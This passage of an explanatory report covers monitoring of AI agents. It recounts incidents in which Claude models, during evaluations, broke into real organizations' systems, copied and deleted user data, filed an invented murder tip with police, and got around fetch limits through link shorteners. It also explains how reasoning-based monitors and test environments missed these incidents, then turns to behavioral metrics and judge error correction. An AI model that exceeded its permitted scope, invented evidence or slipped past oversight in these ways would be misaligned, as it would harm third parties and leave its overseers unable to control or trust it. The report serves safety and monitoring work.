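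A working way to end the task might have prevented at least one of the other break-ins. Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where its target had disappeared, with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns.

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions. The July post also says this of the affected organizations in general, although Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The company that Opus 4.7 entered could have found evidence in its list of users, which included names such as "ctf@example.com" ("ctf" stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left these names.

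PyPI's checks worked, but they covered only the package. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that PyPI traced it to an AI evaluation, and Anthropic later told the PyPI team about the incident. In the meantime, 15 outside systems had installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed login details that Mythos 5 then used to enter that company's database.

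### Limits on what better instructions can do

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to make sure the exercise can be solved, and to monitor runs as they happen. It has also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

Under another new rule, testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still makes sense, but the claim becomes false and encourages the model to treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation.

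Even a clear instruction may lose its effect over a long run. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the beginning would have been much further back.

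### What Claude wrote and what it believed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It based this largely on the models' own reasoning. Mythos 5, for instance, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be its actual belief. The model had been told the same in its instructions, so the belief seemed arguably reasonable.

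By the end of August, Anthropic had become less sure and named two likely alignment problems. In September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, where it keeps pursuing the task even if this could cause harm.

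One reason for the change was a comparison between Mythos 5 and separate copies of itself. Anthropic showed the copies the results of each tool call from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether they came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%.

That gap probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was busy with a task and often didn't mention the issue. The copies also saw each result without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement about internet access, so some of the gap may come from the original model believing that statement.

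A second experiment is more convincing because it tested whether the model's stated belief affected what it did. Anthropic stopped the transcript where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, edited the evidence about whether the target was real, and let the model continue. With stronger signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less frequent.

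The model's belief about whether it was acting on real systems did affect its behavior when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model also acknowledged possible real-world harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27% of answers) than when it answered ordinary follow-up questions (13%).

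The other models had different problems. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization, but conceded every time that it had none when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems. Its transcript accurately recorded a bad decision, so anyone who had read it in April could have recognized the problem.

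The internal research model stopped after recognizing a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. In reruns from the same point, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been mostly luck.

Anthropic's September conclusions have weaknesses too. Other language models graded most of the answers, and rewording a follow-up question could change the reply. Mythos 5's internal activity hinted at doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning.

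It may matter little to an observer whether the model was dishonest or had reasoned its way to a false belief, because the transcript contains the same reassuring text either way. Anthropic found that a monitor relying on the model's reasoning would have missed one of the incidents.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. An outside investigation is valuable because Anthropic has already had to revise its account once, and because Claude did much of the reading and grading.

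Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) address a different question in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They relied solely on the risk report, which dates from August. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

### A murder tip marked as spam

A milder incident began with a harmless assignment, unlike the intrusions, which came from agents told to attack something. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Claude filled out the site's form, saying it might have information about one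 of the murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account.

The assignment, as the Associated Press describes it, did not distinguish between filling in a form and submitting it, or tell the model to avoid certain kinds of sites. On a page for collecting murder tips, the natural example task is to send a tip. Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. A Korean summary of its report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports the company's view that some of the failures might not have happened if the test prompts had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The unclear instructions only partly excuse the model, because a human tester would hardly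 have needed a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case.

The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. In a statement, the department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

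The police waited the full 81 days, but it is unclear how much of that counts as silence time, because the Associated Press doesn't report when anyone at Anthropic first learned of the tip.

Because the tip was labeled as spam, it didn't mislead detectives, but they also didn't find out about it. Fault tolerance in a cloud service is similar, except that the observer has registered the fault and can repair it. The false tip stayed in a folder. If it had looked more credible, it might have reached a detective as a lead, perhaps with consequences for an innocent person. The detective would still have had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI evaluation.

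### The other actions in the October report

The tip became public through Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the behavior into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
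- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. In one case, according to the Associated Press, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the final step.

Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit this description well, because nothing seems to have blocked Claude. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

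In September, Anthropic judged the behavior in the intrusions unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are much less severe, but according to the Korean summary, the ones described in detail happened during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. Claude's tendency to work around obstacles therefore doesn't depend on an instruction to attack.

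Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal. That may well be right, but Anthropic is judging cases that its own agents caused. It withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, though without the names no one else can ask the organizations whether they agree that the impact was minimal.

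### When the affected party notices nothing

Under the 2017 definition, a gray failure requires at least one application that finds the system unhealthy. Anthropic's monitoring detected no fault while Opus 4.7 was copying a company's user records, and there is no sign that the company did either. In the table of four combinations, no detection by either side means "healthy, or a minor latent fault". But the four Opus 4.7 runs had reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data, so the harm was neither minor nor latent.

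When a cloud server fails, the harm is usually detectable by the programs that depend on it. A program using a slow disk, for example, gets a late reply. Copying a record, by contrast, leaves the original in place, so its owner can keep using it without ever seeing an error.

As far as is known, the intrusions never went through a gray stage, in which one of the organizations knew about a break-in and Anthropic did not. Anthropic discovered them first and then told the organizations. The PyPI package is a partial exception, because the registry's checks found it malicious while Anthropic's monitoring showed nothing wrong. If Anthropic had received that result, it could have learned of the incident within an hour.

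The GPT-4o users who enjoyed being flattered also judged a faulty system healthy, but they could have reread its answers and changed their minds. Outsiders never sent Claude a request, so they have no reply to check and no promised result to wait for.

Panorama can't fill this gap, because it collects reports from the callers of a component. In the intrusions, Claude was the caller and the outsiders' systems were the components, and the successful calls looked healthy from Claude's side. To an outsider, a request from an AI agent may look much like any other visitor's, and there is no agreed way to report a suspicious request to whoever runs the agent.

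The person whose information Opus 4.6 read and the user whose account Opus 4.7 deleted each have a relationship with a third party, not with Anthropic. The user may have noticed being unable to log in, but would then have complained to the company, which could easily dismiss a single missing account as an ordinary glitch. Either person could learn what had happened only if Anthropic told the organization and the organization told them.

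Widening the definition of a gray failure to include harm that the affected party hasn't noticed would cover the intrusions. But the current definition is practical because engineers can look for a disagreement between two existing reports, and they have nothing to compare if neither party has reported anything.

Anthropic itself eventually provided the second view of the intrusions by reading old transcripts with a new question in mind, which it could do only because it had kept them. A company that stored only the default fields of the refund agent's dashboard would have had durations, token counts and successful tool calls to search, and could not have used them to tell a real company's database from a fictional one.

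## Defining health signals for an agent's behavior

A transcript helps an observer only if someone has decided what counts as a failure and how to recognize one. Operators have long made such decisions about speed and uptime. For an agent, they also have to define good behavior in terms of something they can count.

### Five decisions behind one number

A behavioral health signal depends on five decisions. The specification states what should happen. The unit of observation is whatever the operator counts, such as a tool call, a run or an outcome. The measure is the calculation, the target is the value the operator wants, and the evidence source is where the facts come from. For the refund agent, one signal might look like this:

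| Decision | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Specification | The refund goes once, in the right amount, to the account that paid for the order |
| Unit | One refund request, from the customer's first message until the money arrives |
| Measure | Requests settled correctly, divided by all requests where the shop owed a refund |
| Target | At least 99.9% each week |
| Evidence source | The payment provider's records and the shop's order records, which the agent can't edit |

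The measured error rate depends on whether the shop counts calls, runs or refund requests. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 runs a day with five tool calls each, and it pays the wrong account in 50 runs. If each of those runs contains one bad call, the error rate is 0.1% per call but 0.5% per run. If J. Novak writes again after five days, the shop has two runs but still only one refund request. If it counts by run, it might even record the second conversation as a success because the agent answered politely.

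The measure also needs a category for each kind of failure. In the food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, the judge could score only whether the agent understood the request, matched the brand's tone, and personalized the answer. The judge wrote 114 notes about problems with shopping carts or order confirmations, and 113 of them ended up as low scores for tone. Half of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed had no suitable category.

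Evidence of an agent's health should come from a source the agent doesn't control. Steinder and Franke argue that the platform around an agent has to guarantee reliability and safety, because a prompt can't. The agent's closing message therefore doesn't prove that the task succeeded and should be checked. The agent's visible reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence as models improve.

### Service levels for ordinary software

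A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of service quality, and a service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that measurement. For example, the share of requests answered within a second is an SLI, and a target of at least 99% for that share is an SLO. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, adds the *error budget*, the rate at which a service may miss its objective. With a target of 99.9%, the refund agent may get 10 of its 10,000 daily refunds wrong. If it gets 50 wrong a day, it uses up its weekly budget of 70 in less than a day and a half.

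Google advises engineers to start from what users care about, even if it is hard to measure, and work back to an indicator. It also says every system should track correctness, but that this is usually not the job of the engineers who keep services running, because correctness often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. For that reason, two teams at the shop could easily each leave it to the other to catch the refund to the wrong J. Novak.

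*Nines are Not Enough* (Mogul and Wilkes, 2019) describes objectives as "insanely hard to specify", even for ordinary services. Its example is "monthly uptime percentage" for a virtual machine. Somebody has to decide whether a month means a calendar month or any 30 days, whether the machine is up when it has started or only when customers can reach it, and whether a period of slow performance counts as an outage. The shop has to make similar decisions about "correct refunds", such as whether a refund is correct if it arrives after three weeks, or if the agent pays the wrong account and a colleague fixes it the next day.

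Mogul and Wilkes describe several other difficulties that carry over to agents:

- An average doesn't distinguish many short outages from a few long ones. Likewise, 50 wrong refunds spread over a day may have many causes, but 50 within ten minutes probably have only one.
- One objective can't serve every purpose. A promise in a contract covers rare, serious failures, while an internal alarm should go off long before that.
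- Some results depend on what customers do. Mogul and Wilkes therefore suggest that providers state what they expect of customers too. The shop could promise a correct refund to anyone who supplies an order number, which would also have prevented the search by name.
- Customers should not rely on the provider's own report of whether it met its objectives, and should prefer objectives that they can verify independently.

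### Checking the result against the claim

The most direct signal compares what the agent says it did with the state of the world afterwards. A useful measure is the false-success rate:

false-success rate = runs reported as successful whose result is wrong / all runs reported as successful

Like the PENDING mark, the check has to start from the order, not from the agent's refund call.

This signal misses failures where the agent claims nothing, such as when it drops a refund request. It also misses side effects, such as the agent changing a customer's address while issuing a correct refund. A second rule can catch these by requiring every change to the database during a run to belong to that customer's request. Neither rule works where no record contains the right answer. The shop can look up which account paid for an order, but the employer has no record of whether a sightseeing tour was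 a conference activity.

The signal may also be late, since a payment can take days to arrive. An operator who needs an earlier warning has to check the account number before the money leaves.

### Staying within permissions

The simplest measure of compliance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine this with how serious the violations are. They give a run's worst violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity, and calculate

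safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations).

An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of its runs. An operator would hardly consider them equally safe, so it is better to report the frequency and severity of violations separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

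Software can check some rules exactly, such as a refund limit, but others require judgment. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect set boundaries when these get in the way of a goal, therefore uses both methods. If mechanical checks confirm violations in a share *m* of runs, and a judge flags a share *q* of the rest, the combined estimate is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*.

If the checks confirm violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the others, the estimated violation rate is 28%. ScopeBench's judge flagged too many runs, so the benchmark also reports an estimate corrected for the judge's errors. The confirmed 10% is a lower limit regardless of those errors.

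Compliance signals miss actions that are allowed but wrong. The refund agent, for example, had permission to pay refunds, and $84 was below any sensible limit. Compliance signals also miss violations of unwritten rules.

### Grounding in sources

An agent's statement is *grounded* if the material it had access to supports it. The measure is

grounding = supported statements / all statements that a source could support or contradict.

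In an example from Red Hat, an agent tells a customer that returns are accepted for 90 days, when the limit is actually 30. The customer returns a $280 product on day 47, and the seller has to accept the return. A judge with access to the policy document could have caught the false statement before the customer read it.

The usefulness of a grounding score depends on the source being right and relevant. Even the confirmation sent to J. Novak was grounded by this measure. An agent can also raise its score by saying less, and it can leave out an important exception without making an unsupported statement.

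### Shifts in tool use

Operators can also look for changes in how an agent works without first deciding whether the changes are bad. Let *P* be each tool's share of all calls last month, *Q* its share today, and *M* the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over all tools. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no tools in common. Rabanser and colleagues use it to compare repeated runs of the same task, but it works equally well for comparing two periods.

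Suppose the refund agent used to call each of its five tools once per run, and after an update it skips the identity check in half of its runs. The check's share of calls falls from 20% to 11%, but the divergence is only 0.011, which is small for such a serious change. On 50,000 calls a day, this is far more than chance would produce, but a holiday sale might shift the shares by as much, so the alarm limit has to be based on the agent's normal daily variation. A direct rule, such as "no refund without an identity check", would be clearer, but someone has to anticipate the problem to write the rule.

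The divergence also doesn't depend on the order of tool calls. An agent that searches, cancels, books and confirms uses the same tools as often as one that searches, books, cancels and confirms, so the divergence is zero. Rabanser and colleagues use a second measure that does depend on order: the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In this example it is 2/4, or 0.5. Neither measure detects a wrong value, so the J. Novak run would look normal on both.

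### Corrections, complaints and reports from outside

Users create evidence when they undo an agent's work or object to it. The shop could track

correction rate = requests that a customer reopens or an employee corrects within 30 days / all requests.

User feedback catches problems nobody wrote a rule for, but it misses errors that users don't notice, don't bother to report or benefit from. User satisfaction is also weak evidence of good behavior, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

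Mogul and Wilkes suggest testing objectives against separate evidence such as outages and support tickets. For an agent, the operator could calculate the share of justified complaints for which all the other signals were normal. These cases are gray failures that someone reported, so the share directly measures how much the observer misses. If 30 of 40 justified complaints concern runs that passed every check, the checks need improvement, even if their own metrics look good.

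People who never used the agent also need a way to complain, so the agent's requests have to identify its operator. A sensible rule is to have a person investigate each of their credible complaints instead of waiting for the rate of complaints to rise, and to measure how long each one takes to reach somebody who can stop the agent.

That is not yet normal practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines a review of 87 papers with three workshops on monitoring AI that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. Workshop participants didn't know where to report a model's behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and agents had no standard identifiers. Even with a good reporting channel, a month without reports proves little, because outsiders may notice nothing, as happened at the organizations that Claude entered.

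### Planted tasks

An operator can mix tasks with known answers into the real ones and measure the share that the agent gets right. For example, the shop could create two test customers with the same name and request a refund for the second.

Planted tasks are an efficient way to test rare situations. If the agent picks the wrong account in 10% of cases with duplicate names, 29 planted tasks with duplicate names have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The requests should take the same route as real ones, since a test that bypasses the production system can miss faults there, as Anthropic's evaluations may have missed its routing bug. The payments have to go to test accounts.

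Planted tasks cover only situations the operator has thought of. The agent may also recognize them, for example from a customer name like "Test User 2." Rao and colleagues cite models that detected when they were being evaluated, and such models may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Recovering the error rate from a faulty judge

Several of these signals need a judge, and judges make mistakes. Suppose that 0.5% of the refund agent's 10,000 daily runs are wrong. A judge catches 80% of the wrong runs and mistakenly flags 2% of the good ones:

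| | Wrong runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 17% of the flagged runs are wrong. The judge is still useful for finding errors, because a person who reads the 239 flagged runs finds 40 wrong ones. Finding as many in a random sample would mean reading about 8,000 runs. But the flagged rate of 2.39% is almost five times the true error rate.

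A correction from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. Let *θ* be the true error rate, *t* the share of wrong runs that the judge flags, and *f* the share of good runs that it flags. The total flagged rate *p* is then

*p* = *tθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives the form in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

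*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the shop, this is (2.39% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), which is 0.5%.

But the shop doesn't know *t* and *f* exactly. If it believes that the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of good runs instead of 2%, the formula gives an error rate of 1.1%. If it believes 2.5%, the result is below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had the same problem when it checked whether products and films that models recommended existed in a catalog. For one film catalog, human reviewers had labeled only three items as missing, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

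Better estimates of *t* and *f* require people to label runs, and many labels are needed when errors are rare. To know the true error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 120,000 labeled good runs to estimate *f* alone. Labeling about 19,000 random runs would achieve the same precision without a judge. The formula is therefore more useful when errors are common or false alarms are very rare.

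Human labels contain errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. The recommendation study also notes that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the people checking it.

If the judge or the gate behind it never flags anything, *p* = 0 and the formula gives zero or less, so no correction can help. Zhang and colleagues point out that their quality gate never flagged anything, even though people had found defects.

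### When the judge's errors change

Even without knowing the exact error rate, the shop can watch for changes. If the rate doubled to 1%, the judge would flag about 278 runs a day instead of 239. The daily count varies by about 15 by chance, so the increase would probably be noticeable within a few days.

This works only while *t* and *f* stay the same. Suppose the shop switches to a model that makes twice as many errors, but its good answers are clearer, so the judge wrongly flags only 1.5% of those good answers. The judge now flags about 229 runs a day, fewer than before. With the old values of *t* and *f*, the formula gives an error rate of 0.37%, so the shop concludes that errors have fallen.

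*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and other models judged the answers. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's quality separately for each model, using *J* = *t* − *f*. The formula divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any mistake. The refund judge has a *J* of 0.78, while one judge in the biology test had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's.

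A judge's error rate can also depend on the material. In the recommendation study, the judge was wrong about 2% of the time on the film catalog but 22% of the time on Amazon's. The shop should therefore remeasure *t* and *f* after each change of model, and measure them separately for very different kinds of request.

### How many runs to read

A shop without a judge can have people read random runs. If 0.5% of runs are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

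1 − 0.995^*n*.

This reaches 95% at *n* = 598, so the shop needs to read about 600 runs. That is enough to discover that the agent makes such mistakes but not to measure how often. Three wrong runs in 600 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

Much rarer events need a different approach. In Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests, six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in. If a random sample covers a share *s* of all runs, the chance that it includes at least one of the six is about

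1 − (1 − *s*)^6.

For a 95% chance, *s* has to be about 39%, or some 55,000 runs. A sample of 600 would have had a 2.5% chance.

Reading more of the riskier runs is more efficient. For example, the shop could have people read every refund above $500 and one in 100 of the others. Each wrong run in the second group then counts as 100 when the shop estimates the total. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a version of this for harmful content, in which one model estimates the risk and another labels the content. It notes that the labeling model may make more mistakes on the risky items, in which case error rates from a convenient test set would give the wrong correction.

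*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Catching each catastrophic failure matters more than knowing the exact rate, so an operator should use software to check every run for those it can recognize, such as a connection to an address outside the test network. For other failures, the operator can check a sample of runs.

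### Current proposals and standards

There is no agreed set of behavioral signals. In Rao and colleagues' workshops, participants discussing how to tell whether a system still works as intended worried less about what to monitor than about how to monitor it. More generally, though, one participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

Some proposals adapt service levels to agents. *AgentSLA* (2025) defines a formal language for service-level agreements about agents and extends an international software quality standard to cover them. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sets an objective for a whole population of decisions and derives an error budget from it. An agent earns more autonomy by staying within the budget, so the refund agent might have to ask a person before each payment until its error rate falls. This is a good use of an error budget as long as the shop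 measures errors independently of the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One metric, outcome consistency, runs each task several times and averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of successful attempts. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task, so the metric makes sense only alongside accuracy. It suits tests before release better than live monitoring, because a deployed agent can't repeat a real action, such as issuing a refund, just to measure consistency.

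*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) takes the opposite approach and combines 20 signals, ranging from processor load to the consistency of the agent's output, into a single Trust Margin from 0 to 100. Liu describes "false prosperity", a condition close to gray failure in which an agent gets worse while outside metrics look normal. The framework also forecasts the score eight hours ahead, and Liu tested it for 15 days on six agent profiles.

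The best forecasting method correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 76.8% of cases. But Liu reports that the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would apparently have done as well. Nearly all forecasts (99.65%) were within 10 points of the later score, but the score only ranged from 54 to 93. More importantly, an accurate forecast of the score doesn't show that the score reflects the quality of the agent's work, and the test included only two periods of decline. Sixteen of the 20 signals depend on data from the framework's own plugin.

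Liu designed the score to change noticeably only when several signals worsen together, which reduces false alarms. It would barely change if an agent paid a refund to the wrong account while every other signal stayed normal. A combined score may help operators decide which agents to look at first, but they still need separate alarms for failures they can't tolerate.

Standards for recording signals are more developed than standards for choosing them. OpenTelemetry has fields for an evaluator's score and for a label such as "pass" or "not_relevant", so a trace can contain the evaluator's verdict next to the response time. Operators still have to choose the evaluator, and a "pass" doesn't come with the evaluator's error rate. The format may also change, so operators who build dashboards on these fields should record which version they use. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*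 that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by August 21.

### Cost, privacy and gaming the measure

Behavioral signals take more work to collect than a heartbeat. If a person needs three minutes per run, reading the 239 runs the judge flagged takes 12 hours a day, and a random sample of 600 takes 30 hours. To reduce measurement work in general, Mogul and Wilkes suggest tracking fewer objectives, accepting less certainty, or measuring less often while a service is far from missing its target. The shop can also start with the signal that takes the least effort. Comparing two account numbers takes almost none, works on all 10,000 runs and would have caught the mistake, so people and judges can concentrate on what software can't decide.

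Privacy is a harder objection, because transcripts contain customers' messages and sometimes their secrets. Rao and colleagues cite the designers of one monitoring tool on the trade-off between privacy and detail, and note that even timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help someone identify its user. Many checks don't need the text, though. The payment system can compare the two accounts and pass on only "match" or "no match", and detecting shifts in tool use requires only the tools' names. A grounding check has to read the text, but it can run where the text is stored and export only the verdict. People will still have to read some transcripts to investigate complaints and to check the judge. The shop can limit who has access to those transcripts and how long it keeps them, though deleting them may destroy evidence of a failure it hasn't yet discovered.

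The third objection is that people and agents learn to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose. A refund agent pressed to avoid wrong payments could refuse every difficult request and still have excellent compliance and false-success rates. A team under the same pressure might loosen the judge so that it flags fewer runs. Mogul and Wilkes mention that an unscrupulous provider could game even a set of several objectives.

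One defense is to pair measures that an agent can't easily satisfy together. If the shop counts both wrong refunds and refunds still unpaid after ten days, refusing difficult requests improves the first number and worsens the second. The shop should also keep some planted tasks out of training and have someone outside the agent's team measure the judge's errors. These precautions make gaming harder but don't rule it out. Once the developers train the agent on a signal, they need different evidence to tell whether the agent has improved.
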